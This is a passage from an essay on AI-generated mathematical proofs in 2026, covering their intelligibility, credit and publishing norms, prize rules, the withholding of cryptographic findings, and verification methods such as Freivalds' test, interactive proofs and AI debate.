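Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. In his view, the computer changed how mathematicians check proofs but not the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued the same year that traditional proofs already rest on evidence of this kind. Anyone who accepts a long calculation in a paper assumes that whoever did it was careful.

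Later events support the replies. In 1981 a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found a significant error in the part of Appel and Haken's proof that had been worked out by hand, and Appel and Haken were able to repair it. Human readers had also missed Kempe's mistake. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, which removed most of the remaining doubt about the programs. But the proof still depends on hundreds of cases, and nobody has found a short argument that shows why four colours are enough.

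The story of Simon describes an AI system that announces theorems in prose too long to read. It describes formal proofs by AI poorly, because anyone can check those with a kernel that Simon had no part in writing.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more space than the usual pile of oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof had about 300 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed 12 referees. After several years they were 99% certain that the proof was correct, but they could not certify it, and an editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

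By then Hales had begun the formal proof. It was finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years, and Hales puts its length at about 500,000 lines. Its purpose was to remove the last 1% of doubt, which the referees would not have removed by reading more.

The Kepler proof had the opposite problem from the Riemann proof. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) points out that people could follow the Kepler proof's ideas but could not be sure that it was correct.

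### What people want from a proof

Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". The Kepler conjecture fits this view well, because a formal proof settled doubts that the referees could not resolve. Reliability explains less of the value of work on sphere packing in other dimensions. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved the problem in eight dimensions with a proof of about 20 pages, which depends on finding one function with exactly the right properties. Within about a week, she and four colleagues had used the same idea in 24 dimensions. All three theorems now have formal proofs and are equally reliable, but only the eight-dimensional proof gave mathematicians a method they could apply directly in another dimension.

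William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, wrote in a 1994 essay that "what we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026, *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*). He thought measuring progress in theorems was a bit like printing out the first 10,000 primes. He also thought the four-colour theorem was controversial because people wanted a proof they could understand, and that doubts about its truth had little to do with it.

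One of Thurston's own results shows that understanding is not enough either, at least when only a few people have it. He had a major insight into the geometry of a large class of three-dimensional spaces, but published incomplete proofs. De Toffoli and Duede recall Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn's 1993 complaint that such a result can become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Other people cannot safely build on it, and they get little credit for filling in the details.

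De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. They want both. The two used to go together because nobody could construct an enormous logical proof without first understanding its main ideas, but AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 came with a Lean proof and a manuscript, but De Toffoli and Duede call it an answer and doubt that it is yet a solution. They add that even an intelligible proof from an AI system would not finish mathematics, because mathematicians also develop concepts, ask new questions, connect distant fields and teach.

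This distinction is less clear in practice. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples to a slower flow. The slower flow amplifies each set of ripples exponentially, so that they dominate just before the next set is added. Tao (2026), who learned some of the key ideas from Buckmaster over the phone, could summarise the strategy in a few sentences, although Alpöge and Buckmaster were still reworking arguments written largely with the help of AI. Their proof was already partly intelligible, and the same can be true of a proof that no one has read in full.

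Mathematicians can also use a theorem without understanding its proof at all. Moradifam notes that they already do this with the four-colour theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, which they accept because the community has verified them extensively. He expects AI to make such "partially opaque" results more common.

The Riemann proof is an example. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be right only if the Riemann hypothesis held for Dirichlet L-functions. The test does a short calculation with each whole number from 2 up to some limit, and a number that isn't prime fails at least once. Eric Bach later showed that for a number n the limit can be 2(ln n)², which is about 950,000 when n has 300 digits. Since 20 November 2026 it has been a theorem that this test never gives a wrong answer. A programmer who knows what Alpöge proved can rely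 on the test without understanding the proof.

Other uses of a theorem depend on how it was proved. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats after six digits, the most possible for 7. Emil Artin's conjecture on primitive roots implies that infinitely many primes p reach the corresponding maximum of p − 1 digits. In 1967 Christopher Hooley derived this from the Riemann hypothesis for another family, the Dedekind zeta functions, which Alpöge's theorems do not cover. To find out whether Alpöge's proof extends to them, someone has to examine how the proof works. An AI system might manage this unaided, but a person who knows only that the kernels accepted the proof cannot even judge whether the extension looks likely.

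People can know that a theorem is true from a checked proof that nobody understands, and the evidence that such a proof is correct can be better than the evidence for many published proofs. They still won't know why the theorem is true or what else the argument might prove.

### Explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Tao (2026) listed three new results in order of how far people had "digested" them, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. In the first two, no outside force acts on the fluid.

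| Result | What people had to read |
|---|---|
| Blowup for the Euler equations | a human-readable proof |
| Blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations | a paper with a clear general strategy that still needed proper writing |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | only the Lean code |

All three had Lean proofs, so the order does not reflect how certain they are. After a very early look, Tao thought that the Riemann proof drew on the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large network of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with the study of symmetry. He expected the proof to take some time to digest, but noted that people could at least ask the author for help.

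Alpöge deliberately published no accompanying paper. He said in his announcement that it would run to more than 250,000 pages and would be inappropriate to post. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he admitted three days later that this number was a joke. The true length is about 60,000 pages, which would take one person five working years to read at ten minutes a page. Alpöge also wrote that he bet most of it was unnecessary.

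Rubinstein had a 164-page explanation online the day after the release and a 265-page version the day after that. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and calls it a working guide for studying the proof. It makes the task smaller in several ways:

- It deals only with the zeta function and leaves out the other L-functions.
- It lists the published results that the Lean code uses, so that readers can see which parts are already familiar.
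- It isolates one statement, the "main inequality (M)", from which the hypothesis follows with the help of two further estimates. The guide proves those two from theorems in the literature.
- It reduces (M) to thirteen numbered hypotheses in the language of classical number theory.
- It works through the simplest case of the construction in full. This case involves the lemniscate, a curve shaped like a figure eight.

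(M) is an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. The connection between such sums and the zeros of the zeta function goes back to Riemann. In the standard version, each power of a prime p has the weight ln p. The prime powers up to 10 are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and their weights add up to ln 2,520, or about 7.8. For larger x, the total up to x is close to x in relative terms, and the zeros determine the size of the difference.

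A zero with real part β makes the total swing above and below x by an amount roughly proportional to x^β. If x is 10¹², x^β is a million for β = 1/2 and a billion for β = 3/4. A strong enough upper bound on the total therefore rules out zeros with a real part greater than 1/2. Apart from the known exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros come in pairs whose real parts add to 1, so this also rules out any with a real part below 1/2. Rubinstein's inequality uses its own weights, but this is why a statement about primes can settle a question about zeros.

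The guide does not prove (M), because it proves none of the thirteen hypotheses outright. It states which facts it takes from the Lean code and lists what remains to be written up. Someone who had only the guide would have a reduction of the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen unproved claims, so certainty still depends on the kernels that check the Lean code. Errors can also enter when Lean is translated into ordinary mathematics, the reverse of autoformalisation. If an AI system misread a Lean lemma while helping to write one of the hypotheses, no kernel would detect the mistake, so mathematicians have to compare the hypothesis with the lemma or prove the hypothesis in the ordinary way.

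Other people worked on the code itself. Luke Sernau's rewritten proof has two editions, a compact one that cut the 17 million lines to 76,000 and one of about 300,000 lines that is meant to be readable. At 50 lines to a page, they would fill roughly 1,500 and 6,000 pages. The readable edition is four times as long, so shortening a formal proof does not necessarily make it easier to follow. In either edition, a reader still has to work out which of the many lemmas contain the ideas.

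Bartosz Naskręcki has also put up a website that tracks who has checked what and outlines the proof. On 28 November, Dunn published *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), an interactive introduction for the public with a chapter on the proof. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote it at his request. As of 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute still regarded "rigorous human understanding" as yet to come and expected reaching it to be arduous (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026).

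Two weeks is not long for this kind of work. Grigori Perelman's three papers on the Poincaré conjecture, posted in 2002 and 2003, totaled fewer than 100 pages, and other mathematicians needed about three years to publish full accounts of the argument. Moradifam describes a smaller case, in which the mathematician Sothanaphan turned an AI system's Lean proof of Erdős problem 728 into a conventional written proof. This shows that people can recover a readable argument from code, but an Erdős problem is a much smaller test than 17 million lines.

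### Can an opaque solution spoil a problem?

A famous problem is useful partly because failed attempts to solve it can produce methods that work elsewhere. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Within about a year, James Maynard and a large online collaboration had reduced that number to 246. Nobody has reduced it to 2, which would prove the twin prime conjecture, but Maynard's method has since helped with many other questions about primes.

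Tao (2026) wrote on 8 September that mathematicians are now using up good problems faster than new ones appear. Anyone can invent more problems, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but most would teach nothing. He compared this to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. Five days earlier, in a passage quoted in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), he had used Navier–Stokes as an example, warning that a mainly AI-generated solution could appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". A company might run the whole search internally and publish the answer without the failed attempts, which would close the problem but teach people little.

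He also retold the story of the gaps between primes as if today's AI companies had existed at the time. In his version, Zhang remains an adjunct lecturer and Maynard leaves the field. The mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin, whom eChai Ventures also quotes, fears that AI solutions will end "entire fields before they have had time to develop".

Tao (2026) argues that promising unsolved problems are now the scarce resource, and that even a rumour that someone is working on one can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians would then have a reason to keep their best questions secret, contrary to centuries of open research.

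There is a precedent in Thurston's early work on foliations, which divide a space into layers. In the 1994 essay, he recalled proving one major theorem after another. Within a few years, people were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He attributed this partly to how he had written the proofs, which few people had the background to absorb. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others how he thought about them, and that field grew. Although this is one man's account of his own career, it shows that correct results can drive people away from a subject, and that how an author explains them can make a difference.

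The AI solutions of 2026 have so far done less damage than Tao feared. Mathematicians had an explanation of the Jacobian counterexample and a family of new examples within days. After the unit distance proof, Will Sawin found a simpler argument and a much better exponent. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result allowed an outside force, and about ten weeks after it was announced, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup without one. Because they relied heavily on AI, this shows that the problem was still productive, but not that people got new ideas from it. In the other two cases, people had a short formula or a short paper to study. The Riemann proof came with neither, so it will be a better test of Tao's worry.

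### Can AI write the explanation too?

If AI systems can explain their proofs, an opaque solution is only a temporary problem. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, the computer scientist Sahai (2026) writes that the systems he has worked with are doing far more than impressive calculations and are "already producing beautiful new ideas". If so, their proofs contain something worth explaining. In his August essay, Tao calls their record on exposition decidedly mixed. Clarity is a vaguer target than correctness, but he expects AI to get considerably better at it.

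In the summer of 2026, the forced Euler proof was hard to understand, even though Lean had confirmed that it was correct. Buckmaster told Scientific American that the models' explanation in English was barely readable. He and Alpöge went through the steps one at a time and rewrote them for other researchers. By November, with heavy AI assistance, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had a proof for the unforced equations that Tao called human-readable. Rubinstein's guide is further evidence that AI helps people explain proofs. Nobody could have written 265 pages on an unfamiliar proof in two days without AI, although those pages do not prove the central inequality.

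AI proofs may be hard to read partly because of how they use earlier results. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) measured how far back proofs reach for the statements they cite. The average distance was 111.2 for AI and 86.3 for people. The AI systems tended to build long chains from basic facts where a person would cite a later, better-known theorem. The paper infers that readers will find such proofs harder, and leaves open how best to steer AI towards more familiar proofs.

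Collas objects that although a theorem can be copied, each reader has to rebuild the understanding behind it through reading, seminars and teaching. Better writing would not remove the need for this work. AI might shorten it by answering questions and supplying examples at any hour, but cannot eliminate it, so a field that receives hundreds of new theorems in a day has to choose which ones to spend time on.

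A fluent explanation can also make readers think they understand more than they do. A better test is whether they can use it to do something new. Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample passes this test because it showed why the map works and where to look for other counterexamples. For the Riemann proof, it would be a good sign if a mathematician proved one of Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses without the Lean code, or explained why the argument does or does not extend to the functions Hooley needed.

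## Who decides that a result is accepted, published or withheld

After a theorem is correctly proved, people still have to decide who gets credit for it, where to publish it, and whether to publish it at all. Different people make these decisions, mostly under rules from before AI systems could prove major theorems. Some decisions are much harder to undo than others.

| Decision | Who makes it | If it goes wrong |
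|---|---|---|
| Naming a responsible author | whoever releases the result | someone can still come forward |
| Crediting earlier work | the authors | a correction helps, but many people only see the first version |
| Publishing | authors, editors and the moderators of preprint servers | others may already have built on the paper |
| Adding code to Mathlib | its maintainers | a repair can affect everything that uses the code |
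| Awarding a Millennium Prize | the Clay Mathematics Institute | the institute can hardly take the money back |
| Releasing a dangerous method | whoever found it | nobody can make it secret again |

### The Leiden Declaration

Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and 14 colleagues wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which reserves credit and responsibility for people. They spent eight months on the text after a workshop in Leiden in September 2025. They ask mathematicians to:

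- list the AI systems and other software they used in a separate section of each paper
- take sole responsibility for the arguments and citations, even where a machine supplied them
- look for the earlier work behind an AI system's ideas, and state in the paper if they cannot trace it.

They want mathematical societies to hold AI results to standards that fit the risks. A society might require a human description of the central arguments, a formal proof, or an outside review before submission. They also want societies to insist on peer-reviewed publication and oppose training AI on papers without consent, and governments to regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing facilities. They say companies that work with mathematicians should follow the standards mathematicians expect of each other and let their employees speak openly about company policy.

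More than 130 people had signed the declaration when it came out on 2 June, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. By late November it had 4,445 signatures. The International Mathematical Union, the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, the Mathlib Initiative and an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University have endorsed it. However, it is not binding, and a company that publishes on its own website can ignore it.

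Tim Gowers took part in the workshop but did not sign the declaration. He agrees with most of the recommendations but doubts the one about authorship (*Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, July). He thinks that if an AI system read the literature, solved problems it found there, wrote formal proofs and explained them well, there would be nothing for a person to take credit or responsibility for. People might get used to theorems without owners, just as they accept that most stars have no name. He thinks nobody should get personal credit for solving the unit distance problem, although several people explained the solution beautifully.

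This is convincing about credit but less so about responsibility. A formal proof doesn't establish that the statement is the intended one or that the result is new. The person who chose to announce the result can be responsible for the announcement without having had any of the ideas.

Gowers would also give more credit to people who explain results. If one person gets a model to solve a famous problem with a single prompt, and another works out the solution and teaches it to others, he thinks the second should get most of the credit. He mainly fears that people will stop spending the years it takes to become experts, so that the literature would keep growing but hardly anyone would know how to use it.

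The mathematician David Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. He notes that citations usually go back only one step. If C uses theorem B, which relied on theorem A, C's author cites B but not A. As AI proofs fill in more of the middle steps, the older human work will drop out of the citations, even if every AI system cites its sources perfectly.

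In June, Bachman also asked what mathematicians should do with a formal proof of, say, the Riemann hypothesis that is 10 billion lines long and has no shorter version. The declaration suggests a human description, but that doesn't help if nobody can write one. People could shorten the proof that arrived in November, unlike the one Bachman imagined.

### Publishing

Most mathematicians post their papers on arXiv before a journal accepts them. In a policy announced in January 2023, arXiv asked authors to report significant use of AI that generates text, and barred them from listing such a tool as an author. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, including any errors or false references from a model. *Nature* adopted similar rules the same month. A few weeks later, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises many academic journals, said that an AI tool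 cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work.

These rules depend on honest authors, and readers learn very little from a bare statement that someone used AI. In *On AI Disclosures*, the computer scientist William Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should require details. He opens the essay by disclosing that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, recall words and help with the bibliography, but wrote all the text himself. From that disclosure, a sceptical reader would know to check the references first.

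Journals can enforce their rules only on papers submitted to them. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts without going through a journal, and withdrew three the next day. Frank Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, finds "tremendous ideas" in the collection but calls the papers atrociously written and says they violate what mathematicians expect about attribution. He advises his colleagues to concentrate on how they hire, publish and train students, which they control, because they have little influence over companies worth trillions of dollars.

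Early publicity also makes results harder to assess. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* gives the example of AlphaProof. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that the system had solved three difficult competition problems, but its methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later. In the press release published by Silicon Reckoner (2026), Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, warns that people will build new results on faulty ones.

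Gowers is less attached to journals. He thinks they add little except prestige, since arXiv already distributes the papers, and he would welcome it if a flood of AI papers brought the journal system down. But he doesn't want a free-for-all, and something would have to replace the referees, who are often the only people with a duty to read the whole argument when a result has no formal proof.

### The dispute over the fluid equations

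In September 2026 the trouble was over credit. Most of the known timeline comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026):

- **1 September:** OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They set their newest internal model to work on all the open ones.
- **5 September:** After 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 AI agents had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. The formal proof took another 17 hours.
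- **After the formal check on 6 September:** OpenAI contacted Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, the subjects of the rumour. It believed that they had solved Navier–Stokes too, and offered a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. It then learned that they had solved a related problem, blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force.
- **7 September:** Alpöge and Buckmaster released their Euler result that night.
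- **8 September:** OpenAI announced its own result.

Because of the race, Alpöge and Buckmaster released their paper far earlier than they had planned, while they were still rewriting it.

OpenAI accepts that the two mathematicians were first with the forced Euler equations. The dispute is about how OpenAI's own effort began and what its models had learned from. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the mathematicians' work before the release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped to improve its models, though it calls this "unlikely".

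The differences between the results are evidence against copying. OpenAI's agents had solved the Euler problem without an outside force, which is a different theorem, and OpenAI says that the proofs differ significantly. The differences are weaker evidence against training on people's conversations, because a model can get better at a subject from conversations without repeating anything in them. Only OpenAI has the records that could settle whether this happened. It offered to show Alpöge and Buckmaster all its prompts, but those don't show what was in the training data.

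The rumour was also useful in itself, because hearing that someone has solved a problem is a good reason to spend a large budget on it. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) on Navier–Stokes alone, and Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) puts the cost at $10 million or more. However, OpenAI started with all the open Millennium problems and some others, and chose to concentrate on Navier–Stokes after its own agents had solved the Euler problem.

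Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, sees a conflict of interest that goes beyond this case. AI companies hold their customers' unpublished notes and grant applications, and can compete with those customers using models that nobody else can buy. Mathematicians already expect a referee not to use an unpublished paper to beat its author to the next result, but no such norm existed for a company that stores drafts. The companies' interests were also hard to separate in this case, because Alpöge worked for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and OpenAI's statement refers to the pair's use of OpenAI products.

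Three days after the announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". It had over 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The medallists argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that mass-produced answers could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

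In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agrees that there is a crisis but points out that some mathematicians want understanding mainly so that they can solve problems. He doesn't want to tell them, or himself, that this attitude is wrong. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Proofs and Prompts* that the idea of mathematical understanding has changed before and will change again. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs together, as they already do with very long human proofs. If mathematicians disagree this much about what their work is for, a company cannot satisfy all of them by changing how it releases results.

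### Adding formal proofs to a shared library

Mathlib's maintainers decide which contributions go into the library after others have reviewed them. Lean's kernel has already checked that the proofs are valid, so reviewers spend much of their time judging whether the code will be useful to others. Mathlib has introduced an "LLM-generated" label to show reviewers which contributions had substantial input from language models.

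For example, someone might submit to Mathlib a proof that x² + y² is never negative for real numbers x and y. The same fact holds for fractions, and for any number system with the usual rules of order and arithmetic. If Mathlib accepted only the version for real numbers, the next person who needed the fact for another system would have to prove it again. A poor definition is worse, because thousands of later theorems may depend on it.

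AI systems can now write formal proofs much faster than people can review them. Some enthusiasts want to use them to formalize all of mathematics now, as a legacy for future generations. There is a good case for this, since published papers contain errors and a complete formal library would expose many of them. Gowers thinks rigorous proof will matter even more in an age of AI, because unreliable results could otherwise pile up much faster than they do today. AI companies also have a commercial reason to support formalization. Alper and colleagues note that proofs a computer can check provide an almost unlimited supply of feedback for training models.

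Avigad and colleagues, who include Kevin Buzzard, also want nearly all of mathematics in formal form, but they oppose doing it as fast as possible. They argue as follows:

1. Most established theorems are not in serious doubt, so a formal proof adds little certainty.
2. Its value therefore comes from what people can do with it, such as generalizing the theorem or connecting it with another field.
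3. Code written only to pass the kernel is hard to use in these ways.
4. A huge library that nobody uses would waste millions of dollars. It could also discourage people from doing the work properly, and set the field back by decades.

Their main example is the formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing, which the company Math, Inc. used AI to finish in February 2026 while another team was still working on it. The team found that cleaning up the company's code was more trouble than it was worth, so they discarded it and continued with their own version, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues also expect Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value. They make an exception for the Navier–Stokes proof, because the written version was mostly incomprehensible and the Lean code gave people a real reason to believe the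 result.

The disagreement depends largely on whether messy code can easily be improved later. In February it apparently could not. In November Luke Sernau's much shorter version of the Riemann proof took only five days, which suggests that such improvements are quickly getting easier. But turning even a shorter proof into a library still requires someone to choose definitions that will suit theorems nobody has formalized yet.

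Avigad and colleagues go further and claim that a bad formalization is worse than none. The sphere-packing case only partly supports this, since the team could delete the code. They fear that bad formalizations would weaken incentives, because a student may get little credit for carefully formalizing a theorem that a company has already formalized badly. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. Buzzard is continuing his own proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, though as a professor with a grant he depends less on such credit than a student does.

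### The Clay Institute's prizes

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of its Millennium Prize Problems. Its current rules date from 2018, and Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) gives four conditions:

- The solution has appeared in a suitable publication, normally a refereed journal of worldwide repute.
- At least two years have passed since then.
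- Mathematicians around the world generally accept it.
- It answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

Nobody can apply for a prize. The institute looks for solutions itself and uses independent articles, books, conferences and awards to judge whether they have been accepted. If it decides to consider a solution further, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. It does not have to explain its decision, and its deliberations normally stay secret for 50 years.

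In a statement on 4 December 2026, the institute said that a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not enough and that mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). The waiting period starts with publication, and Alpöge has not written a paper. Even if a journal had published one on the day he released the code, the institute could not have awarded the prize before November 2028 without changing its rules.

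For a written proof, the two years give people time to find mistakes. That is not long, since the error in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem went unnoticed for 11 years. Several kernels have accepted the Riemann proof, so more time is unlikely to reveal a mistake in it. The wait is still useful because it gives people time to work out an explanation and find out whose earlier ideas the proof depends on.

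Those ideas can affect who gets the money. Grigori Perelman turned down the prize for the Poincaré conjecture because the institute had not included Richard Hamilton, whose work he had built on. The 2018 rules allow the institute to share a prize with the author of earlier work, or to award nothing if it cannot settle who deserves the credit. They have no provision for a solution found by an AI system.

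The institute may face this question first over Navier–Stokes. Under the official description, a blowup with a smooth outside force counts as a solution, and OpenAI proved exactly that. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize, but there is no procedure for claiming it, so the institute could still decide to consider the solution.

### When releasing a result could do harm

A correct method for breaking encryption can do far more harm than a wrong theorem. Much of the encryption on the internet is secure only because nobody can quickly factor numbers with hundreds of digits or solve similar problems. A fast method would let eavesdroppers read messages they recorded years ago, and replacing the encryption in phones, browsers and banks would take years.

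In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

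The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to go further by pausing their cryptography research and limiting any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies' statement did not announce a pause. The agency has an interest in preventing a dangerous release, but it also breaks other countries' codes, and this arrangement could give it early access to new attacks that the people who design encryption didn't know about.

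The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She reasons that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others can find the same weakness, a pause mainly delays the people who would fix it.

Two cases from cryptography suggest that withholding a result only delays its publication, but that the delay can be useful. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, discovered the encryption method now called RSA. The agency kept it secret, and three researchers in the United States published it four years later. In 1974 IBM's researchers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept it secret at the National Security Agency's request. Outsiders published it around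 1990, about 16 years later, but IBM had already designed its own cipher to resist the attack. A delay can therefore help if the people who build encryption know what to fix. It would probably be much shorter today, because several companies run similar AI systems.

Outsiders can sometimes confirm that a secret method works. If a company could factor very large numbers, a sceptic could multiply two secret 300-digit primes, send it the product and see whether it returned the right factors. This test would be convincing and would reveal almost nothing about the method. The test can't confirm an attack that is better than the known ones but still too slow to run, which a company could accurately describe as no immediate threat. Cryptographers have to read the argument itself to judge such an attack, so the company has to decide which of them to trust with it.

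## Checking an answer from a system more capable than the checker

A sceptic can test a company's factoring method even if she could never have invented it. She sends the company the product of two secret primes and checks whether it returns those primes. With many questions put to AI systems, the right answer is harder to recognise, and the people who receive the answers may know less about the subject than the system does. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have worked out how much a weak checker can establish about a stronger solver's work. Their results are surprisingly strong, but they apply only to claims that someone can state exactly.

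### Freivalds' test

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes n³ multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that a checker who tosses coins can test a claimed product with far less work. Suppose a solver claims that A times B is C, where

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  51 |
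```

The bottom right entry of C should be 50, but the checker doesn't know that. She tosses a coin for each entry of a vector r, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails. If AB = C, then A(Br) must equal Cr. Say the coins give r = (0, 1). Then

- Br = (6, 8)
- A(Br) = (1×6 + 2×8, 3×6 + 4×8) = (22, 50)
- Cr = (22, 51).

The two results differ, so C is wrong. The checker has multiplied a matrix by a vector three times and has never worked out AB. There are four vectors she could have drawn:

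| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |

Half of the vectors expose the error here, and at least half do for any wrong answer, whatever the size of the matrices. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then d × rⱼ plus a sum that does not involve rⱼ. For any fixed choice of the other entries of r, that sum is fixed, so changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes entry i by d. The entry therefore cannot be zero for both values of rⱼ, and at least one of them exposes the error.

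Each round therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, and k independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. For 20 rounds, that probability is less than one in a million. A correct product always passes. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the school method takes a trillion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test take at most six billion.

The bound holds against a solver of unlimited ability, as long as the checker draws r at random after she receives C. If the solver could predict that she would use (1, 0), it could put any errors in the second column undetected. AlphaEvolve had the same advantage when its evaluator measured functions at fixed points.

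### What interactive proofs guarantee

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined the interactive proof, in which a checker with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited power. If the claim is true, a prover who follows the rules can convince the checker. If the claim is false, any prover has only a small chance of convincing the checker, who can reduce that chance by asking more questions.

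A prover might claim that two networks of 100 points are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. A renaming would prove that they are the same, but it is much less obvious how to prove that none exists. The checker can test the claim by secretly tossing a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffling the names of its points, and asking the prover which network she started from. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the networks are different, but can only guess if they are the same, because the shuffled copy then gives no information about which one was picked. After 20 correct answers in repeated tests, the checker can be confident that the networks differ, although she has no idea how the prover tells them apart.

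In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a checker can verify, by asking questions, the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer takes. In the dormitory problem, a clerk who can ask questions can therefore confirm that no acceptable selection exists, even where nobody knows a short certificate.

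The guarantee holds only if the checker does her own calculations correctly and keeps her coin tosses secret until the prover has answered. An honest prover may need an enormous amount of computing power to answer. Most importantly, both sides need an exactly stated claim. The networks are two definite lists of links, so "different" has one meaning. A claim that a drug is safe, or that a research plan is promising, has no such definition for a checker to use in generating random questions. Even when a claim is exact, the protocol can't detect whether someone wrote down the wrong one, so people have to review formal statements.

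### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed applying the idea to ordinary language. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. The researchers hoped that a judge who could not find a flaw alone could still recognise it when the opposing system pointed it out.

Debate works well when a dispute can be broken into parts. Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of 1,024 numbers. The first gives a subtotal for each half, the judge checks that these add up to the claimed total, and the second debater picks the half whose subtotal he thinks is wrong. They repeat this with the disputed half. After ten rounds, the judge has done ten additions instead of the 1,023 needed to compute the total herself, and the debaters disagree about a single number, which she can look up.

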